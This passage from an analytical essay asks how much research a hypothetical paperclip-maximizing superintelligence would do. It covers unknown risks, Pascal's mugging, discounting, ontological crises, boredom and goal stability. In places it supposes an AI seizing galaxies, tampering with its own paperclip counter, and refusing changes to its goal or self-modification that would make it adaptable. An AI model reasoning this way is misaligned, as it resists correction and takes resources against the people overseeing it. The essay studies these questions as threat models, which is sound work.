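The argument also depends on how hard the laboratories would be to replace. The machine could melt down some paperclips and build new laboratories, as long as it still had the designs and a working factory. It might therefore need to keep only a small, well-protected core in each galaxy. Larger reserves would be useful mainly against dangers that developed faster than it could rebuild.

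### Dangers nobody has thought of

The machine would also have to estimate the chance of dangers it had never imagined. It couldn't give a probability to each one, but it could estimate how often something new turns up. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed one method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) explains that the chance that the next item is of a new kind is roughly the fraction of items so far that were the only one of their kind. If a million accidents included 20 that were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next accident would be of a new kind would be about 20 in a million. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes related work on how many animal species collectors have missed and how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

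The Good-Turing estimate falls to zero once every kind of accident has happened at least twice, which would be a dangerous conclusion for the machine to draw. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyzes a rule that avoids this. After *T* observations that included *k* different kinds of thing, the chance that the next will be new is

(*α* × *k* + *θ*)/(*T* + *θ*)

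Here *θ* reflects how strongly the agent expected new kinds of event at the start, and *α* reflects how much each new kind leads it to expect more. Suppose a million accidents have fallen into 100 kinds, with *α* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1. The chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 51 in a million. After another 99 million accidents of familiar kinds, it falls to about one in two million. It would keep falling as long as no new kind appeared, but never reach zero.

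With *α* = 0, the final figure would be one in 100 million, about 50 times lower. As with the search for useful anomalies, the machine's starting assumptions would still matter even after a very long record. The machine would also have to estimate how many new kinds of accident would be disastrous, with no past disasters of that size to count.

Another approach is to ask how large the total danger could be, given that nothing has happened yet. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did this for natural threats to humanity, including unknown ones. If the chance of extinction is *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

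*e*^(−*μt*)

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. That would be extremely unlikely if the annual risk of extinction were above one in 14,000, and the risk is probably below one in 87,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this probable limit to one in 870,000.

A quiet record alone can't show that the machine is safe for much longer than the record has lasted. This is a serious limit, because production might take 100 billion years. By the same standard as those lower figures, ten billion quiet years would show only that the annual risk was probably below about one in four billion. A risk just below that level would still be very likely to destroy the machine during the next ten billion years.

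Survivors' records might also be misleading, because nobody is left to record a disaster that destroys every observer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a machine could have this problem too. In their simplest model of how observers arise, correcting for it never raises the upper limits by more than a factor of two. The distortion is severe only if observers need a nearly fixed, very long time to appear. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that such disasters bias estimates from the historical record.

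Even an unbiased survival record can understate the risk if the danger is growing. As the universe ages, bubbles of decayed vacuum from a larger region of space and time could reach any given point. Kashyap and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed rate of bubble formation, the danger today is 3.7 times its past average and will eventually rise to about 15 times today's level. The record also doesn't cover dangers that the machine would create, such as any from dismantling a billion galaxies.

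### Experiments that could cause the disaster

Research can be one of these new dangers. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more strange matter. One influential study put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, based on how often cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

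Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a gap in such safety arguments five years after the collider started running. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can only exist on a planet that has survived. They reasoned that if disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years, and that accelerators add a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

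*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that this reasoning also contains a fundamental error. If disasters happen at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's age isn't evidence about that rate. The reply is right about disasters that destroy one planet at a time. But vacuum decay could destroy a region before any planets formed there, so the Earth's late formation is some evidence against frequent decay.

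*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below one in 10^40. The chance of an error in the reasoning is far larger. Suppose the agent made the same estimate for an experiment that threatened its whole stock of matter. Taken literally, the estimate would imply an expected loss of about 20 million metric tons, a tiny fraction of a single star. But if the reasoning had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the expected loss would be 10^8 stars.

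The machine would have less evidence that its experiments are safe than people have for theirs. Cosmic rays show that collisions somewhat beyond the reach of human colliders are safe, but a direct test of quantum gravity would need far more energy than any of those collisions. Stone and colleagues asked 20 physicists how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay if our vacuum is metastable. The average answer was 18.8%, but 11 said 0%, and some of them argued that the hot early universe would already have triggered any possible decay. Five gave between 90 and 100%, reasoning that sufficiently advanced technology could do anything the laws of physics allow.

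If an experiment had a one in a million chance of destroying the stock, it would be worth running only if it were expected to raise output by more than one part in a million. Early on, many experiments might meet that standard. Once production methods were close to their limits, few experiments in basic physics would, so the machine could stop some research because of this danger before it would have stopped to save matter. It could also postpone a risky experiment until it had a better theory, since a disaster, unlike most delays, would be irreversible.

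The agent couldn't make an experiment that might trigger vacuum decay safe simply by doing it far away. A bubble of decayed vacuum would expand at almost the speed of light, so it could reach almost any place that could receive the results. If the agent did the experiment in a galaxy too distant for the bubble to reach the others, the results would never reach them either.

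## How the wording of the goal changes the answer

So far the agent has wanted to make as many one-gram steel paperclips as possible from a finite stock of material, and has not minded how long it takes. Changing any of these conditions can change how much research it does, and in some versions research never tapers off.

### A goal that the agent can complete

Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It soon makes them, but it can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or one paperclip might not meet the specifications. So it tests them repeatedly and acquires more resources for further tests. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

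Suppose an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips counts success as 1 and failure as 0. Its first count leaves a one in 1,000 chance of an error, and each new test catches 90% of the errors that earlier tests missed. After 20 tests, the chance of an error is one in 10^23. A paperclip maximizer would stop long before that, because checking 32 paperclips can't gain it more than 32 paperclips, so the checks are never worth more than 32 grams of iron to it. But the agent that needs only 32 paperclips has no other use for iron, and it could use all 10^20 stars for tests.

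Many of these tests would have to be real research. Recounting the paperclips in the same way would soon stop helping, because a recount couldn't settle the remaining doubts. All the agent's sensors might share a fault, or its theory of metals might be wrong. It might also be in a computer simulation, which Bostrom thinks a superintelligent agent could take seriously. To reduce these doubts, it would need physics, computer science and perhaps philosophy. Someone who wanted inquiry to continue for as long as possible might therefore prefer this agent to the maximizer, although all its research would serve to check the count of 32 paperclips.

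Small changes to the goal would end the testing. Bostrom assumes that the agent loses nothing it values by running the tests. If each test used one star, and the agent counted each star used as a loss of 10^−12, it would stop after nine tests. An agent that wanted at least 32 paperclips, rather than exactly 32, could make a billion spares instead of checking so carefully, though the spares wouldn't help if it had misunderstood what a paperclip was.

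Testing could also end by accident. A test with a one in 10^25 chance of damaging a paperclip would do more harm than good once the chance of an error was lower than that. If the agent's computer stored the chance of success as an ordinary 64-bit number, it would round that chance to exactly 1 after 14 tests, and the agent would see no benefit in a fifteenth.

### A goal with no upper limit

The paperclip maximizer's goal has no upper limit, but that makes little difference as long as its supply of matter is finite. The supply is finite only if current physics is right. Dark energy might fade and leave every galaxy within reach, or the machine might learn to turn dark energy into matter. If more research had any chance of leading to endless production, that chance could outweigh everything the machine could make from 10^20 stars.

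Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that our distant descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, correctly, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can use their resources to create a utopia or to look for an infinite payoff anyway. If they value any chance of an infinite payoff above any finite good, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search. They become more and more certain that it will fail, but carry on because they never become completely certain.

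A paperclip maximizer that reasoned like this would do the opposite of what Yudkowsky predicted. It would continue its research while its production dwindled, and it might never make a paperclip. The difference would not be obvious at first, because collecting matter and learning physics would help with both ordinary production and finding a way to produce forever. The two aims would conflict only when the machine had to decide what to do with the last of its matter.

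The possible gain doesn't have to be infinite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

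Extremely large numbers cause trouble because they can have short descriptions. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of assigning probabilities, halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. But a few extra bits can describe a vastly larger payoff, so payoffs can grow much faster than their probabilities shrink.

The same problem arises without a mugger. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a law of physics that would let the machine make 3↑↑↑3 paperclips. The hypothesis has a probability of about one in 10^301, but its expected gain is still vastly greater than the 2 × 10^53 paperclips the machine could make by fusing 10^20 stars into iron. Yudkowsky worried that tiny differences between probabilities like these would determine everything an AI did, and wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

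### When the sums have no answer

An agent that tried to add up all such possibilities might get no usable result. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a similar problem affects any agent with an unbounded, computable utility function that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its evidence. The proof goes roughly as follows:

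1. List all computer programs, and let *B*(*j*) be the largest number that any of the first *j* programs produces. *B* repeatedly overtakes any function that a computer could calculate.
2. For each *j*, there is a hypothesis that fits the evidence and makes the size of the agent's utility at least *B*(*j*).
3. These hypotheses become less probable as *j* rises, but their probabilities stay above a limit that a computer could calculate. *B*(*j*) therefore outgrows the improbability again and again.
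4. Infinitely many hypotheses each change the sum by at least 1, so the sum never settles on a finite value.

So a computable utility function gives such an agent finite expected utilities only if the function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and has to choose a long-term policy. This version covers only goals about the agent's own perceptions. De Blanc compares this assumption to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The theorem doesn't cover a machine that wants actual paperclips, so its expected utilities might or might not be finite.

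These results undermine the argument for endless research too. The number of paperclips can't be negative, so if the sum diverges, every plan has infinite expected utility. The formula then ranks endless research no higher than immediate production or doing nothing. To do research forever, the machine would need another rule, such as always choosing the plan with the greatest chance of endless production.

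### Whether to act on tiny chances

Beckstead and Thomas show that every solution has an unpleasant consequence. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with 99.9% probability, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and its owner dies that night.

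Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough, and timid to refuse one of the exchanges however large the prize. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for the reckless option. Its main example is a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a life by preventing malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson concludes that the research is the better choice, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

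Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Rejecting the conclusion also leads to strange results. If the total value of good things has a limit, the value of helping people today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on what happened in ancient Egypt. A paperclip maximizer whose goal had such a limit might have to estimate how many paperclips existed in galaxies it could never reach before deciding how much physics to do.

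Recklessness also has strange results. A reckless player values the St Petersburg gamble above every prize it offers, so they would give up whatever they won to play again.

Both papers are about what it would be better to choose, so they don't establish what a machine would choose. Its preferences would depend on how its goal came about, and that goal could have an upper limit whether or not philosophers think it should.

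### What a limit would change

Suppose the machine's utility is

*N*/(*N* + *K*)

where *N* is the number of paperclips it makes and *K* is the number it could make from its whole stock. Using the whole stock gives a utility of 1/2, and endless production gives 1. If *p* is a small chance of endless production, it is worth giving up about 2*p* of the stock for it. A chance of one in a million is worth 2 × 10^14 stars, and a chance of one in 10^20 is worth two. As the machine became more certain that endless production was impossible, it would spend less on looking for it, and research would taper as Yudkowsky predicted.

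A limit has this effect only if it is low enough. If *K* were a million times what the stock could produce, a one-in-a-million chance of endless production would be worth about as much as converting the entire stock.

A limit can also create new reasons for research. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the accepted history is true, the world is already nearly as good as it can be, and further benefits add almost nothing. So it may be better to do something that helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely event that the conspiracy is real. Similarly, a machine near its limit might concentrate on the small chance that it had far fewer paperclips than it thought, and so behave like the agent with 32 paperclips.

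The machine could instead ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in 10^15. Whether it continued research would then depend on whether it considered experiments one at a time or together. Under Laplace's rule, after 10^15 failed experiments, the next one has about a one in 10^15 chance of success, so the machine could stop. But the next 10^15 experiments together have an even chance of producing at least one success.

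Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the most extreme results of each plan, except to break ties. This avoids some problems of that kind but makes the threshold very abrupt. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

There are other reasons to disregard such chances:

- *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests that very small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory. The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a related point, which is that following expected value pays off reliably only over many bets, and we live only once. Wilkinson answers that many different people make choices that affect the world, so some of their long shots will succeed. A singleton that staked its whole stock on one long shot wouldn't have this protection.
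- Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers whether people should allow for mistakes in their own estimates of expected utility. A machine might suspect an error if its calculations told it never to make anything, but even a small chance that the calculations were right could bring the problem back.
- Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty", which makes a hypothesis less probable the more people it puts in one person's power. Yudkowsky objected that this could dismiss such a hypothesis even when it was probable enough to take seriously. It is also unclear how the penalty would apply to paperclips. Hanson's reasoning is that hardly anyone can be in such a powerful position, and a paperclip could never have been in the machine's place.

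### An impatient agent

An agent that prefers paperclips now to paperclips later has less reason to do research. Suppose the machine could produce at a steady rate for 100 billion years, and a new method would raise its output by 1%. Without impatience, and then with each year counting 1% less than the year before, the method is worth

1% × 100 billion years = 1 billion years of output

1% × 100 years = 1 year of output

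The second line uses 100 years because all the future years add up to 100 after discounting. Impatience that would seem mild in a person therefore makes the discovery a billion times less valuable.

| Discount per year | Most that a lasting 1% improvement is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 1 billion years of output |
| One part in a billion | 10 million years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 years |
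| 1% | 1 year |
| 10% | about five weeks |

These figures assume that the improvement arrives immediately. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an improvement that took 1,000 years to discover would be worth only about 23 minutes of output. The machine would therefore do some quick engineering and then start production. It would delay production by at most a year for a 1% better yield, whereas a patient machine would wait 50 million years.

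Impatience alone need not stop the machine from spreading through space. Bostrom points out that the present value of matter collected in the far future shrinks toward zero, but so does the present value of the resources used to send a probe to collect it. If a probe is worth launching today, a similar one will be worth launching in 100 million years.

This argument leaves out a constant factor for the delay between launching a probe and using what it finds. That delay may be only a few years between neighboring stars. But the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, and at a discount rate of 1% a year, a paperclip made there would count for less than 10^−10,000 of one made now. The machine might settle its own galaxy star by star and then stop at the edge. It would have no use for research into faster intergalactic probes or the future of dark energy.

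Discounting also makes endless production much less attractive. At a discount rate of 1% a year, steady output forever would be worth the same as 100 years of undiscounted output. But discounting wouldn't help against a hypothesis in which the agent could get 3↑↑↑3 paperclips next week.

### What counts as a paperclip

The machine might also be unsure what its goal means. Suppose it has thought of a paperclip that needs only a tenth as much iron, but there is a 90% chance that its goal doesn't count anything so light. Its whole stock of iron could make 1 unit of standard paperclips or 10 units of light ones. Because the light ones have only a 10% chance of counting, they are also worth 1 unit on average. If the machine could settle the question before using the iron, it would expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units.

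Settling the definition would nearly double the agent's expected output, so it would be worth up to 47% of the stock. If the factories were already within 1% of perfect, all the remaining engineering could add only about 1%, so settling the definition would be by far the most valuable research left.

A more extreme design can make it less valuable to learn whether the design counts as a paperclip. A gram of iron contains about 10^22 atoms, so if an object of a million atoms could count, the machine could make 10^16 times as many paperclips. Even with a one in a million chance that such objects counted, they would give 10^10 units on average, where one unit is the value of using all the iron for ordinary one-gram paperclips. The machine would choose the tiny objects without further study, because knowing the answer first would add less than one unit. It would then almost certainly end up with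 nothing that counted as a paperclip.

The goal also needs to specify when to count the paperclips. If only those that exist at the end count, the supply of iron sets the limit. If every paperclip ever made counts, the machine could melt its paperclips down and make them again. Producing a kilogram of iron from hydrogen and helium releases enough energy to melt that kilogram about 500 million times, while all the steps from mining one planet per star to converting all the dark matter multiplied the total by about 94 million. Capturing the heat and reusing it would raise the total further, so a machine with this second goal would have much more to gain from research into saving energy.

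The research needed to define "paperclip" depends on how the machine stores its goal. If the goal were a precise formula, the machine would not need to interpret it. If the goal were to make whatever its designers meant by "paperclip", the machine would have to study people, their language and perhaps the offices where they use paperclips. If a trained neural network scored the objects, the machine would search for whatever got the highest score, which might look nothing like a paperclip. If nothing in the goal determined the definition, research could not find it, and the machine would need a rule for choosing one.

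### When new physics breaks the definition

Even a precise definition of a goal can fail if it relies on a mistaken picture of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them. It has to translate its goal into the new model's terms before it can plan.

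De Blanc proposes matching each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, so that each model can be used to predict the other's behavior and observations. The agent then values a new state according to the old states that match it. De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers a fifth. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent would still go to the right end.

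Other goals would not translate as neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, the translation would have given the new middle position about half the value of success. A paperclip maximizer could likewise discover objects that counted as half a paperclip. If each took less than half the matter of an ordinary paperclip, it would make them instead. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models, so a machine with a detailed model of the universe would need to do more research on translation.

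The concept of a paperclip may survive new physics better than most concepts. If Carroll is right about ordinary matter, no future theory will change how bent steel behaves. Cosmology could cause more trouble, because an infinite universe might already contain infinitely many paperclips, and making more would not increase the number. The machine would then have to decide whether only the paperclips it made itself counted toward its goal.

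One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate its perceptions instead of changing the world. A machine that wanted a high reading on a paperclip counter could tamper with the counter, and most of its later research might be about protecting the counter.

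In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis (2016) argues that a rigid paperclip maximizer could not do pioneering science. Gillis thinks people survive radical changes in their beliefs because they hold many perspectives at once and their values can shift as they combine them. If this is the only way to cope with such changes, any agent capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. It might still be dangerous, but its goal would drift away from paperclips before it took over the universe.

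De Blanc's corridor example shows that an agent can sometimes adopt a new model and keep its old goal, so flexible values are not always necessary. But the change in that example, from four positions to five, is much smaller than a typical scientific revolution. Gillis's argument would be stronger if every workable method of translating a goal into a new model changed the goal a little, because a machine that went through many revolutions could then end up with a quite different goal.

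## Whether research would come to be valued for its own sake

The estimate so far assumes that the paperclip maximizer wants knowledge only to make more paperclips. If it also came to want discoveries for their own sake, it would keep doing research after the research had stopped helping it make more paperclips.

How much more research the machine would do depends on how strongly it wanted discoveries. On the simplest ceiling curve, a machine interested only in paperclips would spend 10^10 stars on research. If each tenfold increase in research brings one more first-rate discovery, as in Rescher's law, a machine that valued each such discovery as highly as 10^15 stars' worth of paperclips would spend about 4 × 10^14 stars. That is some 40,000 times as many, yet it would bring fewer than five extra discoveries and use only about four millionths of the stock. Even a strong taste for discovery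 could therefore leave research with a tiny share. Only an agent that cared about little else would put most of its stars into research.

### Boredom as a useful habit

Tim Tyler, the reader who objected to Yudkowsky's 2009 prediction, thought that nobody would need to build such a taste into a machine. He argued that getting stuck doing the same thing is a common fault that keeps agents from reaching their goals, so any agent that has to do science, develop technology and build spaceships will learn to avoid it. He calls this learned avoidance boredom. His example is a gold-mining agent that tires of unprofitable research but never of digging holes.

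Tyler thinks human boredom works partly in the same way. People seldom tire of food or sex, so evolution could not give them one rate of boredom for everything and had to make it depend on the task and the situation. He also doubts that a machine would explore first and settle down to tedious production afterwards, because learning how to expand through a galaxy takes galaxy-scale experiments, which last a very long time.

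Yudkowsky replied that there is a best way for an ideal agent to divide its effort between exploring and using what it knows, but said that following it would lead to a future people would find worthless. The agent has less reason to explore as it learns, whereas people go on wanting novelty after it has stopped being useful. He imagined an AI with every human value except boredom. It would take the stars apart and fill the universe with minds living through the most exciting moment ever found, over and over.

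Tyler's gold miner fits this reply rather well, because an agent that tires of research when it stops being useful will gradually do less of it. Another reader compared Tyler's argument to saying that an efficient machine feels hunger whenever it needs fuel. Tyler answered that he meant only the behavior, and that the feeling was a side issue. Only the behavior affects how much research the machine does, but the feeling would matter to someone who hoped that a love of knowledge would survive.

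His point about galaxies is harder to dismiss, since the machine could learn some things about settling galaxies only by settling them. But it would be expanding anyway, so it would not have to set aside much extra matter to learn them.

A commenter on *Against Against Boredom* raises a different objection. Yudkowsky's picture seems to assume that the best method stays the same once the agent has found it. The commenter says the dinosaurs made roughly that mistake, and that an agent in a changing world survives only if it keeps searching. This is true, but an agent that calculates the value of information would already take it into account. Suppose there were a 1% chance that conditions in some galaxy had changed enough to waste 10% of the galaxy's remaining output, and the agent could fix the problem once it knew. Checking would be worth 0.1% of that output, so the agent would check even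 if it had no liking for novelty. It would also face fewer changes than the dinosaurs did, because much of the change that living things face comes from other living things.

### Machinery against getting stuck

In 2025 John David Pressman, a programmer who builds AI agents, gave a more technical version of Tyler's argument. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Once the model repeats itself, it becomes more likely to do so again, and it can end up producing the same word indefinitely. An agent built on such a model needs a way to break these loops. Pressman suggests that boredom is either a way of preventing loops over several timescales or a drive to explore more when learning slows down. He gives a 90% chance that our AI successors would have some version of boredom.

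He gives the same figure for continual active learning, in which an agent keeps choosing new things to learn from. His evidence is that successful agents so far tend to work this way, including humans and Voyager, an NVIDIA agent that plays Minecraft.

Pressman combined these with four other traits that might lead people to see an AI successor as valuable:

| Trait | Pressman's probability |
|---|---|
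| Conscious | 80% |
| More than one mind exists | 90% |
| The minds care about each other | 99% |
| Gets bored | 90% |
| Doesn't tamper with its own reward | 80% |
| Keeps learning actively | 90% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 46%, which he lowered to about a third because the list was incomplete. He then multiplied the chances of lacking each trait and got four in ten million, his estimate for the classic paperclip scenario. He advised readers to take the numbers seriously but not literally.

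Commenters pointed out that multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the traits are independent. The traits probably aren't, since one decision about how to build an agent could affect several of them at once. If we know only the six separate probabilities, the chance of having all the traits could be from 29% to 80%, and the chance of having none could be from zero to 1%. The upper limit of 1% is 25,000 times Pressman's result.

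A more serious objection is that a paperclip maximizer could have every trait on the list. One commenter described a self-aware maximizer that runs many cooperating copies of itself, avoids loops, keeps learning and makes real paperclips. Even if the figures were combined correctly, they would give the chance that an AI lacks all six traits, which is not the chance that it maximizes paperclips.

Both of Pressman's 90% figures could also be right without affecting the taper. A mechanism that breaks loops has to distinguish being stuck from succeeding. A model that writes the same word a thousand times is stuck, but a factory that has made the same paperclip 10^30 times is serving the machine's goal. Human boredom makes a similar exception, as Yudkowsky notes, because people don't get bored with breathing. If the mechanism kept interrupting the factories, the machine would make fewer paperclips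 and have good reason to adjust the mechanism.

### Land's argument that intelligence pursues itself

Land goes further than Tyler or Pressman. He claims that an AI that pursues intelligence for its own sake, and improves itself without restriction, will outcompete one that has to serve a petty outside goal. He starts from the aims that help almost any agent, such as survival, resources and efficiency. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat these as means, but Land thinks they are the only ends that matter because, he argues, nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating means. Since greater intelligence improves every other means, he concludes that it is the end toward which minds develop.

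*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) presents a current version of this argument. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it argues that when self-improving agents compete in a complicated world, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent have a lasting advantage.

Jessica Taylor, who has also written about Land's ideas, finds a similar ambiguity in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle" go with almost any goal. An agent with each combination may exist in the mathematical sense, but some combinations are much more natural and likely than others.

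According to the 2026 post, a narrow goal takes work to maintain. A paperclip maximizer has to preserve the meaning of "paperclip" through every revolution in its understanding of physics. It has to keep treating paperclips as its final aim after discovering that it acquired this aim by accident, and it has to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wanted only more intelligence would not have to do this work.

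The post also appeals to human history. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex, status and exploring the next valley, and these have developed into motives for launching rockets, building particle colliders and doing abstract mathematics. The post argues that if human drives changed this much once people could think well, we shouldn't expect a far more intelligent machine to keep a small, literal goal forever.

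### How much a narrow goal would cost

The argument that protecting a goal takes too much effort depends on how much it slows a machine's growth and how long the competition lasts. Suppose two machines each start with one kilogram of equipment and compete for 10^20 stars. One spends 1% of its effort on keeping its goal intact, so it completes 99 doublings in the time its rival takes to complete 100. Growing from a kilogram to the mass of all the stars takes about 167 doublings, so the slower machine would end up less than two doublings behind, with about a quarter of the stars. If it spent 10% of its effort, it would end up with about one star in 100,000. Nobody has measured the real slowdown, and a machine that did most of its thinking before it expanded could make it very small.

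A reader of the post doubted that selection favors intelligence, arguing that ants are very successful and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few very clever ones. The reply was that ants are not competing for control of the universe, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

All of this requires competition, which the basic case leaves out. The post admits that this is the crux, because a machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once. It answers that a singleton would still need intelligence to watch for surprises, repair itself and keep its descendants under control. That is a good reason for the machine to stay intelligent, but a paperclip maximizer could do all of these things to protect its paperclips, and without rivals it could not be outcompeted by a more efficient machine.

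Competition could return if the goals of the machine's copies began to differ. A copy that valued expansion more than paperclips might leave more descendants, and its goal would spread. The machine could guard against simple copying errors fairly easily. If every copy had to match a 256-bit checksum, about one random error in 10^77 would go unnoticed. But a checksum can't detect when a copy begins to interpret the same stored goal differently, which a scientific revolution might cause.

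Selection among galaxies would also have few generations in which to act. If each settled galaxy sent probes to two more, settling a billion galaxies would take about 30 generations, whereas Lenski's bacteria needed more than 31,000 to evolve a way to eat citrate. Far more copying could happen within each galaxy, but those copies would be close enough to check one another. Land's argument is therefore strongest for many competing AIs and weakest for a singleton that secured its goal before it spread.

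The post lists observations that would count against its view. One would be increasingly capable models that kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world. Another would be self-modifying systems that still protected whatever goal they inherited.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

Even without competition, the machine might reflect on its goal, find it pointless and choose a better one. The usual reply is Bostrom's argument that the goal would be stable, because the machine would have to judge any new goal by the one it already had.

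The supplement to If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone suggests that it redesign itself to feel happiness. The AI can correctly predict that it would enjoy being happy and would never want to change back. But it declines, because it can also predict that it would then spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. People would reason the same way about a pill that made them want titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it they would beg not to be cured, but that doesn't give them a reason to take it.

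The 2026 post calls it contradictory that a machine could be reflective enough to take over the universe without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. But the machine could notice this and not mind. Parents can know that their love for their children came from evolution without loving them any less. Learning where a goal came from changes an agent's plans only if the agent already cares about where its goals come from.

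Pressman thinks a paperclip maximizer is very unlikely but reaches a similar conclusion about stability, arguing that an agent that changes its goal halfway through a long plan wastes the effort it has already put in. So the further ahead an agent plans, the more stable its goals should become.

This reasoning applies to any goal, including a love of knowledge. If training had already made the machine curious, it would have as much reason to keep that curiosity as to keep its interest in paperclips. Its training may therefore matter more than anything it works out later.

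Humans are an example of how a means can become an end during such a history. Yudkowsky thinks boredom may have evolved because it made people explore, and that people now explore for its own sake. Evolution had no way to calculate the value of information for each person in each situation, so people evolved a general liking for new things. According to the supplement, language models might acquire ends in the same way. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random could develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating, though they probably wouldn't match human curiosity. The basic case avoids this possibility by assuming the machine starts out wanting only paperclips.

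### Whether an agent would adopt curiosity

The supplement argues that an agent needn't love discovery in order to investigate, because it can calculate the value of information. This is a reply to the argument that a machine without curiosity might still decide to give itself some, since a mind that never investigated anything would miss a great deal and, in the strongest version of the argument, might even die from not knowing some fact. According to the supplement, that argument wrongly assumes that an agent must either love discovery or never look for anything.

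An agent that already does research well as a means to its goal would not need a love of discovery. People open car doors to get in and out of cars, and it would be strange to want a drug that made opening them delightful. The drug wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and someone who became addicted might keep opening and closing the door without getting in. Chess players protect their pawns when that helps them win, and becoming fond of the pawns would probably make them play worse. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players even though it won't enjoy winning.

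The paperclip maximizer could predict what would happen if it adopted the taste for discovery described at the start of this section. It would use about 4 × 10^14 stars for research that yielded almost no extra paperclips, which is a loss by its present goal.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the machine can calculate well. An agent with little computing power might do better with a rough habit, such as always investigating surprises, than with a poor calculation. But it could adopt the habit without coming to value discovery for its own sake, and drop it when it stopped being useful. A machine with a star's worth of computers would seldom need such a habit.

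The supplement also suggests that an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That would be likely only if the drive were a habit that the AI's other goals didn't endorse. If the AI valued discovery for its own sake, replacing the drive would mean giving up something it wanted, so the argument from the titanium cubes would favor keeping the drive. The supplement partly allows for this, since it predicts the change only in AIs that don't prefer to learn in an emotional way.

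### Agents designed to want knowledge

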